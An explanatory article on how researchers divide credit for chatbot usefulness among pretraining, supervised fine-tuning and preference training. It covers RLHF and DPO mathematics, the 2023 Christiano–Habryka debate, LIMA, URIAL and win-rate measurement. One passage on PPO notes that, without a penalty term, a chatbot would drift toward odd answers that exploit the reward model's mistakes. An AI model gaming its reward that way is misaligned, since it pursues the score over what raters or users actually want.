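# Measuring usefulness when crediting chatbot gains to scale, supervised fine-tuning and preference training

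## The training stages and the dispute over credit

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that its developer has trained in several stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text comes first and takes nearly all the computing. In supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then adjusts the model using judgements about which of two answers is better. Researchers have disagreed sharply about how much each stage contributes to the finished chatbot's usefulness, partly because "useful" has several meanings, and a stage that looks decisive on one measure can look minor on another.

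### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. During pretraining the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so as to lower the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

over text gathered largely from the internet. The loss is high wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Out of this comes a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. When people credit a chatbot's abilities to "scale", they mean the parameters, data and computation that go into this stage.

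A base model can contain a great deal of knowledge and still be awkward to use. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives an example with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, continued with similar requests to explain gravity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible continuation, since the prompt could appear in a list of exercises, but it doesn't give the user the explanation they asked for. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, used the same example when he told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from doing what the user wants. A skilled user can get around the problem with a few-shot prompt, which places worked examples before the request so that an answer becomes the likely continuation.

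Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removes the need for this trick. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some they had written themselves. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on these answers much as before, by predicting the next token. Given the moon prompt, an SFT model might write (in an invented example): "Some astronauts flew to the moon in a rocket. They walked on it, picked up rocks and came home." This is roughly what a contractor would have written, and of roughly the same quality.

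Two measures of the SFT models already diverged at this stage. After one pass through the example answers, the models began to do worse at predicting held-out answers, but further passes kept improving the ratings people gave them. OpenAI made 16 passes.

### Preference training

An example answer shows the model one acceptable response, but not how much worse a different response would have been. Preference training supplies that information. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps.

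The first step produces a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, across some 33,000 prompts. The reward model reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and puts out a single number, $r(x,y)$. For each pair, training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

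where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point makes it about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only differences count, so a score means nothing by itself.

Reward models predict human preferences only roughly. Ouyang and colleagues found that theirs predicted about 72% of the choices of the contractors whose choices they were trained on, and about 70% of the choices of other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

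In the second step the chatbot trains against this instrument. It starts as the SFT model, receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score from the reward model. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts it so that high-scoring answers become more probable. No person needs to read these answers. The quantity that PPO pushes up is, on average over prompts and answers,

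$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the SFT model gave to it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term. That term is a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. If an answer has become ten times as probable as it was, the penalty is about $2.3\beta$. Without some such restraint, the chatbot would tend to find odd answers that the reward model scores highly by mistake, because no rater ever judged anything like them.

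After this stage, the answer to the moon prompt might be warmer and fuller, as in another invented example: "A long time ago, some very brave astronauts rode a giant rocket all the way to the moon! They bounced around, because you weigh much less up there, and left footprints you could still see today." Many raters would choose this answer over the SFT version, but their preference doesn't show whether the child learns more from it.

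Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford published in 2023, uses the same kind of comparisons but needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning. The idea rests on a piece of algebra. For any given reward, the chatbot that does best on the penalized objective above has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

That is, it takes the SFT model's probabilities and tilts them towards high-reward answers. Turned around, the equation expresses the reward in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so when this expression goes into the reward model's loss the extra term cancels. What remains is

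$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

and the developer can minimize this directly on the chatbot. Training widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers, each measured against the SFT model.

Imitation and preference training overlap more than these definitions suggest. OpenAI chose its final SFT model partly by the reward model's scores, so the baseline already reflected some preference information. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the 2023 post at the centre of the dispute described below, noted that OpenAI had apparently made one later model, text-davinci-002, by fine-tuning on the outputs that reviewers had rated highest. This is a form of imitation, but the examples were selected using human preferences. Writers disagree about whether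 to call it RLHF.

A more recent addition, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), can cause a worse confusion because it can use the same algorithms as RLHF, including PPO. RLVR rewards a model when its answer to a mathematical problem matches the known answer, or when its program passes a set of tests, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. Developers began using it on a large scale only in about 2024, well after the launch of ChatGPT. If "reinforcement learning" has made a current chatbot much better at mathematics, that isn't evidence of what preference training did for earlier chatbots.

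### The dispute of early 2023

The argument over credit took shape in January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Paul Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021 and had helped bring the method to language models. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended that work against the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. He argued partly that RLHF did not yet matter much commercially, that imitation learning worked nearly as well, and that cruder techniques could fix many of the obvious problems.

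Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, found this baffling. ChatGPT had just become a sensation, and he thought RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3, so RLHF must deserve most of the credit. He put the effect of ChatGPT's success at around $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, chiefly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

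The premise was too strong, because ChatGPT was built on GPT-3.5, a newer set of models that Christiano said was significantly more capable than the previous generation. He also thought other changes mattered more than RLHF. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with the end user, whereas earlier models had mainly served developers, and had released it in a form that far more people could easily try. The public had also not noticed how good language models had already become, so much of the progress seemed to arrive at once. Christiano compared two GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and judged that RLHF had added a real but modest improvement over supervised tuning.

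None of this refutes Habryka's conclusion. A newer base model and a better interface might both have been necessary, and the product might still have failed without RLHF. The important question is what would have happened if OpenAI had instead trained ChatGPT by supervised learning on good dialogues. Christiano argued that the effect would have been very similar. Habryka identified this as the likely crux and disagreed. He argued that RLHF is more flexible about what a developer can train for, and that good supervised data would have been much harder to produce. He also thought it would have given less control over details, including whether the chatbot said controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that supervised data, if anything, gives finer control, and that earlier chatbots had failed mostly because their underlying models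 were far weaker. He conceded that supervised fine-tuning gives worse results, so the remaining disagreement was over how much worse and whether the difference was decisive.

In the same thread, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, attributed the excitement mainly to a free and convenient chat interface. She guessed that a journalist or venture capitalist would have been about as impressed by a chatbot built from imitation and clever prompting. Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 with poor results, and found ChatGPT qualitatively better at dialogue on the day of its release. Both accounts are impressions that don't isolate the effect of RLHF, and the two models Barnett compared differed in interface as well as training.

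Another comment suggested that both sides could be partly right. Supervised tuning and RLHF might differ only modestly in how often they produce good answers but more in how often they avoid bad ones, which matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a product. If so, comparing typical answers would understate RLHF's value to a company. Habryka later cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot in support of his own view.

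The dispute over credit mattered to people concerned with AI safety because many of them regarded RLHF as safety research. If RLHF had made chatbots commercially viable, work meant to reduce the danger from AI had also attracted money and competitors. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) drew this conclusion in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. He thought AI would still be getting only minor press coverage if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users could easily provoke into saying terrible things. He admired Christiano's essay but thought it only partly confronted the consequences. Christiano argued that other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and that holding it back would have hidden how capable the models were, leading to a more abrupt change later.

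Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the $10 billion than it had seemed. Habryka was comparing it with total AI investment of perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added 2% to 5% to a total defined that broadly. They never settled how much of the effect was due to RLHF.

### Four meanings of "useful"

Christiano cited head-to-head comparisons of answers, while Habryka cited an estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023. The two kinds of evidence don't contradict each other, because a chatbot with only a modest edge in the comparisons could still attract that many users.

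A chatbot can be useful in the sense that people prefer its answers. To measure this, a person reads two models' answers to the same prompt and picks one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Preference training targets almost exactly this quantity, so we should expect it to do well on this measure.

The chatbot may instead be accurate on benchmark questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and law, which are scored against known answers regardless of whether anyone likes the response. A base model can often be tested on the same questions, given a suitable prompt, so researchers can examine how much of the ability was there before any fine-tuning.

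Another measure of usefulness is whether people keep using a chatbot after they try it. Usage comes closest to what investors look at, but it also reflects price, publicity and what people's friends are using. John Schulman, who led ChatGPT's development, recalled in an interview with Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that OpenAI tried it on 30 or 40 friends and family members before the launch, and that they liked it but didn't rave about it. He was surprised when it became popular with the public, and attributed its success to its being easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, and perhaps to its making fewer things up. Either the chat window or the training could have made it easier to use, and usage figures alone cannot separate their effects.

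Finally, a chatbot is useful if it gets the task done, whatever anyone thought of the answer when they read it. For example, the program runs, the letter gets the refund, or the child understands the moon landing. This is probably what most people mean by "useful", and it was OpenAI's starting point. Ouyang and colleagues defined a helpful model as one that helps users solve their task. However, their main measure was the preferences of contractors, who had not written most of the prompts and, as the paper acknowledges, could misread what the user had wanted.

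## How credit can be divided between stages

Even if Christiano and Habryka had agreed to judge ChatGPT by a single measure, such as the share of tasks it completes correctly, they could not have worked out what percentage of its score came from RLHF. They would first have had to choose a baseline, an order in which to count the stages, and a unit for the gain. Two people who accept every score in a study can still disagree about credit if they make these choices differently.

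### Why the order matters

An invented example needs only four models. A developer pretrains a small and a large base model, then gives each the same post-training, meaning SFT and preference training together. On a test marked out of 100, the models score as follows:

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 30 |
| Large | 20 | 70 |

The small base model scores 10 and the large post-trained model scores 70, a gap of 60 points. If we add scale first, it raises the score from 10 to 20, and post-training adds the other 50 points. If we add post-training first, it raises the score from 10 to 30, and scale adds the other 40. Scale's share of the credit is therefore one sixth or two thirds, depending only on which we add first.

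This happens because the two ingredients interact. If their separate effects added up, the large post-trained model would score 40, which is the original 10 plus 10 for scale and 20 for post-training. It scores 70, and the extra 30 points appear only when both ingredients are present. The scores are no basis for crediting those points to one ingredient rather than the other.

One way around the problem is to ask what would have been lost without a given stage. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define a stage's effect in this way:

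$$\tau_S = \gamma(x, \theta) - \gamma(x, \theta_{\setminus S})$$

Here $\gamma$ is the model's performance on an input $x$, $\theta$ is its final parameters, and $\theta_{\setminus S}$ is the parameters the same training run would have produced without stage $S$. In the example, this reasoning gives 40 points to scale and 50 to post-training, which adds up to 90 points out of a total of 60. Both numbers are correct, since each is the number of points that would be lost if one ingredient were missing, but they aren't shares of the total. Christiano and Habryka were mostly arguing about a counterfactual of this kind, and a large effect for RLHF doesn't rule out an equally large effect for the base model.

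Repeating a large training run without one of its stages takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate a stage's effect from the original run, using a first-order approximation that adds up the effects of single steps. They tested it on image classification and toxic text detection, which are very different from chatbot tasks. An additive approximation is also likely to be least reliable where stages interact strongly.

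### Shapley values and the choice of scale

Game theory offers a standard way to get shares that do add up. In 1952 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing the winnings of a group by averaging what each player adds over every order in which the players could arrive. For an ingredient $i$ out of a set $N$ of $n$ ingredients, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

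where $v(S)$ is the score with only the ingredients in $S$ present. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two ingredients there are only two orders, so

$$\phi_{\text{scale}} = \frac{10 + 40}{2} = 25, \qquad \phi_{\text{post-training}} = \frac{20 + 50}{2} = 35.$$

These sum to 60, as they should. In effect, the method splits the 30 points of interaction equally, a convention about fairness that the data do not require. A company that already owns the large base model and is deciding whether to pay for post-training should consider the 50 points it would gain and ignore the 35.

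Researchers tend to use Shapley values for components that they can easily add and remove. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates them for the layers of a network, and *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates them for nine sources of preference data. Each data source has three values, one for each reward model used to score the results, so even a fair division of credit depends on the measure used.

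The division of credit also depends on whether gains are measured as differences or ratios. With ratios, the order of the stages makes little difference in the invented example. Scale multiplies the score by 2 if it comes first and by 2.33 if it comes last, and post-training multiplies it by 3 if first and 3.5 if last. In natural logarithms, the total gain is $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$, and the Shapley values are about 0.77 for scale and 1.18 for post-training, equivalent to factors of 2.16 and 3.24. The interaction made up half of the gain in points but is about 8% of the logarithmic gain.

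The same models can show a different interaction when their scores are compared on a different measure, so a claim that scale and post-training "amplify each other" means little unless the measure is stated. Ratios are not obviously the right choice for a test with a maximum of 100, because a model that scores 70 cannot double its score. Log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, allow for the ceiling and are the natural measure for a reward model's predictions. In log odds, the interaction is 29% of the gain. The Shapley share of scale happens to stay close to 40% on all three measures, but it could easily vary with other scores.

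### Combinations that developers rarely train

Separating SFT from preference training in the same way would take eight models: a small and a large one, each with neither stage, with SFT only, with preference training only, and with both. The two with preference training only are nearly always missing, because developers rarely apply preference training to a model that has had no SFT. A rater's choice between two continuations that both fail to answer the prompt would provide little information. Ouyang and colleagues followed the usual sequence, so their results show what preference training adds to an SFT model, but not what SFT would add to a model that already had preference training.

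Developers sometimes start reinforcement learning directly from a base model when they can check the answers. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, analysed five such runs on the open model Olmo-3. These runs used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), so they don't show what preference training does when applied directly to a base model.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) varies part of the order of the training stages. The study trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along five paths: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, by DPO and then GRPO, or by GRPO and then DPO. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards.

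The training material came from American opinion surveys. For each pair of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, the researchers kept the questions on which the two groups' majorities disagreed. They then built eleven training sets, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. This let them compare a model's leaning with that of its data. If 70% of the examples favour one group and the model sides with that group 90% of the time, it has amplified the imbalance by 20 percentage points.

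All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data had covered, and the choice of path mattered more than the choice of model or demographic attribute. SFT, then DPO, then GRPO produced the least amplification, and reversing the last two steps produced much more. Liu and colleagues suggest that after DPO, most of a model's samples give the same answer, which leaves GRPO with few differences to learn from. DPO doesn't depend on fresh samples, so it can still have a strong effect when it comes last.

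The order of training changes the finished model, which is a deeper problem than the one in the invented example, where only the order of counting varied and the large post-trained model always scored 70. The Shapley formula assumes that each set of ingredients has a single score $v(S)$, yet DPO and GRPO together gave two different results depending on their order. A later stage can also erase what an earlier one did. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data removed models' existing leaning in every case, whereas DPO on balanced data left it mostly in place.

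The study measures values, so it doesn't estimate how much any stage contributes to usefulness. It also starts every path with SFT, because the models first had to learn to reply with an option number. The same design would work for usefulness if tasks with checkable results replaced the survey questions.

### LIMA and the choice of baseline

Preference training looks more valuable when compared with a poor SFT model than with a good one. In early 2023, developers usually relied on large SFT datasets or RLHF, often both. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked in *LIMA* how much of this was necessary. They fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on just 1,000 examples, with no preference training. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 in the consistent tone of a helpful assistant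 and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other chatbots on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer to be at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57% of cases. LIMA's answer was judged at least as good 46% of the time against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Zhou and colleagues took the results as support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people.

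LIMA's result against text-davinci-003 seriously challenged the view that RLHF is indispensable. It is much weaker as a measure of how to divide credit between stages, because the two models differ in pretraining as well as in later training. Isolating the effect of RLHF would require comparing LIMA with the same 65-billion-parameter model with RLHF added, which the experiment doesn't do. The researchers also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they acknowledge considerable contact between the writers of the training prompts and the writers of the test prompts.

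Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that a few examples may teach a model the style of a good answer without the substance. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet an LLM judge, GPT-4o, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's only 0.24%. On questions that required several steps of factual reasoning, however, the judge preferred the copy trained for that task, which was also more accurate.

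They also found that format errors nearly stopped falling after about 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples rose into the thousands. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a one-billion-parameter model, where a little SFT was enough to teach the answer format and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

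*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion than LIMA. It argues from another success with 1,000 examples, this time in reasoning, that pretraining sets a limit which no later training can raise. This doesn't follow, because if a thousand examples bring out an ability, the model had probably acquired most of it already. The result doesn't show what a model might learn from much longer post-training.

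### A prompted base model as the baseline

An even lower baseline is a model with no fine-tuning. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) put a fixed text of about 1,000 tokens before each user's request. It contained general instructions for an assistant and three example answers, each with a friendly opening, an organized list and a closing summary. They tested this method, called URIAL, on 1,000 requests, with GPT-4 and ChatGPT scoring the responses from 1 to 5.

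Llama-2-70b, a base model from Meta, averaged 3.33 with a simple template and 4.74 with URIAL. The model was unmodified in both cases, and only the text before the question differed. Meta's chat version, which had gone through SFT and RLHF, averaged 4.67. Post-training therefore raised the score by 1.34 points relative to the first baseline and lowered it by 0.07 relative to the second. For the smaller Llama-2-7b, the corresponding gains were 1.57 and 0.14.

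Lin and colleagues also had the 7-billion-parameter chat model write an answer, then checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position. The base model's first choice matched the chat model's token 77.7% of the time, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three choices 92.2% of the time. Most of the exceptions were matters of style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". This is good evidence that the base model already held most of the relevant knowledge, but weaker evidence that post-training did little, because the base model was always given the chat model's earlier words. Changing one token near the start can turn a refusal into an answer, or a list of questions into an explanation.

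URIAL did less well on other tests. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, in which an LLM judge scores answers to a question and a follow-up, each out of 10. The base version of GPT-4 averaged 6.50 with URIAL, against 8.99 for the finished GPT-4. Llama-3-70B averaged 6.40 with URIAL, against 8.74 for its official chat version. Much of the gap came from the follow-up questions, which were absent from URIAL's three examples. On these, the GPT-4 base model with URIAL scored 5.04 and the finished model scored 9.03.

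Zhao and colleagues found that the baseline's score also depended on how text was generated from the model. URIAL always took the most probable next token and penalized repetition. Under those settings, one Mistral base model scored about 6.6 on the opening questions without any examples in the prompt, against 7.0 with URIAL, so some of the prompt's apparent benefit came from the settings. The fine-tuned version scored well under nearly any settings, which is a benefit of post-training that a comparison at the best settings would miss.

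InstructGPT shows the same sensitivity on a smaller scale. Raters preferred it 85% of the time over plain GPT-3, but only 71% of the time over GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt. In log odds, the prompt removes about half of InstructGPT's advantage.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to put LIMA, URIAL and their critics on a common footing. They ask how much information someone has to add to a model before it reaches a given level of performance. Formally, the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is

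$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

which is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score when it can use the model. A prompt, a set of training examples and a small change to the weights all count as programs. So a critic can say that 1,000 examples don't exhaust what a model can learn, and a defender can say that they get it most of the way, without contradiction. The two are talking about different values of $\delta$.

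In these measurements, pretraining made the model's performance on GSM8K possible, and post-training reduced how much further adaptation was needed to reach it. With the best adaptation found, a randomly initialized copy of Olmo3-7B solved 1.1% of the GSM8K problems and the pretrained model solved 67.6%. Bringing the pretrained model to that level took an adaptation of about five million bits, or some 600 kilobytes. After post-training, adaptation beyond about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference, because the model was already close to its best.

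The collapse is partly an artefact, since the developers of these models had included GSM8K training problems in the post-training data. The estimates are also upper bounds, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. Program length doesn't measure the effort of finding the program, which matters when asking whether a company in 2022 could have managed without RLHF.

### Credit leakage

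SFT can be credited with gains that came from another model's preference training. If a developer uses a chatbot trained with RLHF to write the example answers, and then trains a new model to imitate them, the new model's training record lists only SFT. But some of its good behaviour comes from the preference comparisons used to train the first chatbot.

Microsoft's Orca shows how several stages can share the credit for a gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes Orca as a 13-billion-parameter model that was fine-tuned on detailed explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. Some of the credit belongs to this fine-tuning, but the method needs a better model to imitate. Both teacher models had been through RLHF and larger pretraining runs, so those stages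 deserve some of the credit too.

Leakage can occur without copying answers. URIAL involves no training, but Lin and colleagues took its instructions from Llama-2-chat. They also styled its three examples after ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose answers they found better structured and more engaging. In the InstructGPT study, two researchers each spent an hour looking for good few-shot prompts for GPT-3, and the study used the reward model to choose among them. LIMA's examples came from people, but it still drew on human preferences in a looser sense, because the answers it took from Stack Exchange were all top answers with at least ten net votes. In a separate test on a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues found that filtering such answers for quality and style raised the model's helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale.

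A model can inherit traits that aren't visible in its training data. Liu and colleagues used their opinionated models as teachers to train smaller ones on material with no explicit opinion questions, and the smaller models still acquired the teachers' leanings.

Christiano claims that imitation would have worked nearly as well as RLHF. Once ChatGPT existed, it could write good dialogues cheaply, so a later model that performs well with SFT alone may show only that imitation is enough when there is already a preference-trained model to imitate. Testing his claim would require SFT data written by people, at a cost OpenAI could have afforded in 2022.

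### Computation as a common unit

Points on different tests aren't comparable, so Davidson and colleagues convert improvements into computation. If $f_0(C)$ is the performance of a model pretrained with computation $C$, and $f_1(C)$ is its performance after some enhancement, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}, \qquad \text{where } f_0(C') = f_1(C).$$

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5 means that a developer would have needed five times as much pretraining computation to get the same improvement without the enhancement. This measure is useful for dividing credit because it expresses the gains from scale and post-training in the same unit, computation, which can also express how much each stage used.

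Ouyang and colleagues published figures for the compute used to train InstructGPT, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine doing $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day. The table lists these figures beside the gains in rater preference that Davidson and colleagues estimated from the same study.

| Stage of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Relative to pretraining | CEG on rater preference |
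|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | 3,640 | 100% | |
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.13% | more than 30, over prompted GPT-3 |
| RLHF | 60 | 1.6% | more than 130, over SFT |

Multiplying the two gains gives the overall estimate of more than 3,900, achieved with about 2% of the pretraining computation. The computing figures exclude the contractors' labour. The gains are lower bounds because the available models ranged only from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters, so no single comparison could have shown a gain of more than about 130.

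Davidson and colleagues call the figure overly optimistic because RLHF optimizes for rater preference. They put the gain at more than 130 on three other benchmarks, two for summarization and one for truthfulness, but on many benchmarks they found no gain. The figure also depends on the baseline. They credit the few-shot prompt alone with a gain of more than 130, so the same multiplication starting from unprompted GPT-3 would have given more than 500,000.

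CEGs of that size should be treated with suspicion, because a CEG can be enormous either when an enhancement is very good or when extra pretraining barely helps on the chosen measure. The invented example shows how quickly a CEG can grow. Suppose the large model used ten times as much computation as the small one, and base models keep gaining 10 points for every tenfold increase. Post-training lifts the small model by 20 points, which is a CEG of 100, and the large one by 50 points, which is a CEG of 100,000.

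An equally reasonable measure is how much computation post-training saves at a fixed score. If the scores of post-trained models rise in a straight line from 30 to 70 over the same tenfold increase in computation, a post-trained model needs about one eighteenth of the large base model's computation to match its score of 20. The same four scores can therefore give factors of 18, 100 or 100,000. Davidson and colleagues note both the dependence on scale and the alternative definition, and treat their individual estimates as rough.

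Credit can also be measured per unit of change to the weights, which ranks the stages very differently. Shiromani measured how far an update shifts a model's next-token predictions relative to a random weight change of the same size, and called this ratio leverage. It was about 1 for long stretches of pretraining, no better than random, about 5 for SFT, roughly 400 to 1,500 for RLVR, and roughly 400 to 23,000 for DPO. Leverage depends heavily on the training recipe. It fell in most of the controlled SFT and DPO runs as the weights moved further from their starting point. On one model, a plain version of DPO had about a fifth of the leverage of the developer's published version, mainly because of its loss function and smaller batches.

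The ranking compares change per unit of weight movement. It doesn't show which stages matter most, because they move the weights by very different amounts: about a third of the weights' total size for the stretches of pretraining, 15% for SFT, and 0.1% or less for DPO. The pretraining figures also cover only late stretches, when the model could already write fluent text. Leverage also doesn't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones.

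### What goes into "scale"

Besides using more computation for pretraining, developers improve the architecture, the data and the training procedure, so that the same computation produces a better model. Converting everything into computation hides these improvements. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this algorithmic progress makes training about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, two years of progress are equivalent to a 36-fold increase in computation, slightly more than the lower bound of 30 for SFT in the table above.

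In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have contributed more than computation to recent capability gains. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still described computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two contributions are hard to separate even in principle, because more computation makes possible the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

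Algorithmic progress can also overlap with post-training. An estimate based on the scores of finished models may count an improvement in SFT or reinforcement learning as an efficiency gain, and adding a separate allowance for post-training then counts that improvement twice. So when a newer chatbot outperforms an older one, the gain left after subtracting RLHF's contribution is not all due to a larger pretraining run.

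## Pairwise win rates

The best early evidence for preference training came from head-to-head comparisons, in which raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of models with fewer stages of training. A win rate depends on who wrote the prompts, which model supplied the other answer, who judged the answers and how the evaluator handled ties.

### How votes become scores

An evaluator gives two models the same prompts, preferably ones that neither was trained on. A rater then compares their answers without knowing which model wrote which. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, the rater is whoever typed the prompt. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues) reports over 1.5 million votes on more than 100 models.

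Arena's voters can also declare a tie or mark both answers as bad. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the "both bad" votes and counts a tie as half a win for each side. Other analysts drop ties. If a model wins 50 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 20, its win rate is 60% by the half-win rule and 62.5% without the ties. Many ties reveal little about the models because, as *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) points out, they often come from questions so easy or factual that any two competent answers would look alike.

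For two models, the win rate is enough. With dozens of models, many pairs rarely meet, and evaluators usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a single score $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j).$$

The fitted scores are the ones that make the observed votes most probable. A reward model relies on the same formula, except that it scores single answers and not whole models. Leaderboards usually convert the scores to Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess, by multiplying them by $400/\ln 10$ and adding a constant. A win rate of $p$ then corresponds to a gap of

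$$D = 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

points. A gap of 100 points means a win rate of 64%, and 400 points means odds of ten to one. In May 2026, according to Moondra and colleagues, only 50 points separated the first model on Arena's leaderboard from the fiftieth. By this formula the first would win about 57% of their meetings.

### The InstructGPT comparisons

OpenAI hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and chose them with a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor scored several answers from 1 to 7, flagged faults such as invented facts, and then ranked the answers from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. It asked contractors to put helpfulness first when it collected training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the evaluation criteria didn't exactly match the training criteria.

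The test prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. These customers had typed the prompts into the Playground, a web page for trying out models, mostly while using early versions of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues recognized that such prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they also evaluated the models on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results barely changed.

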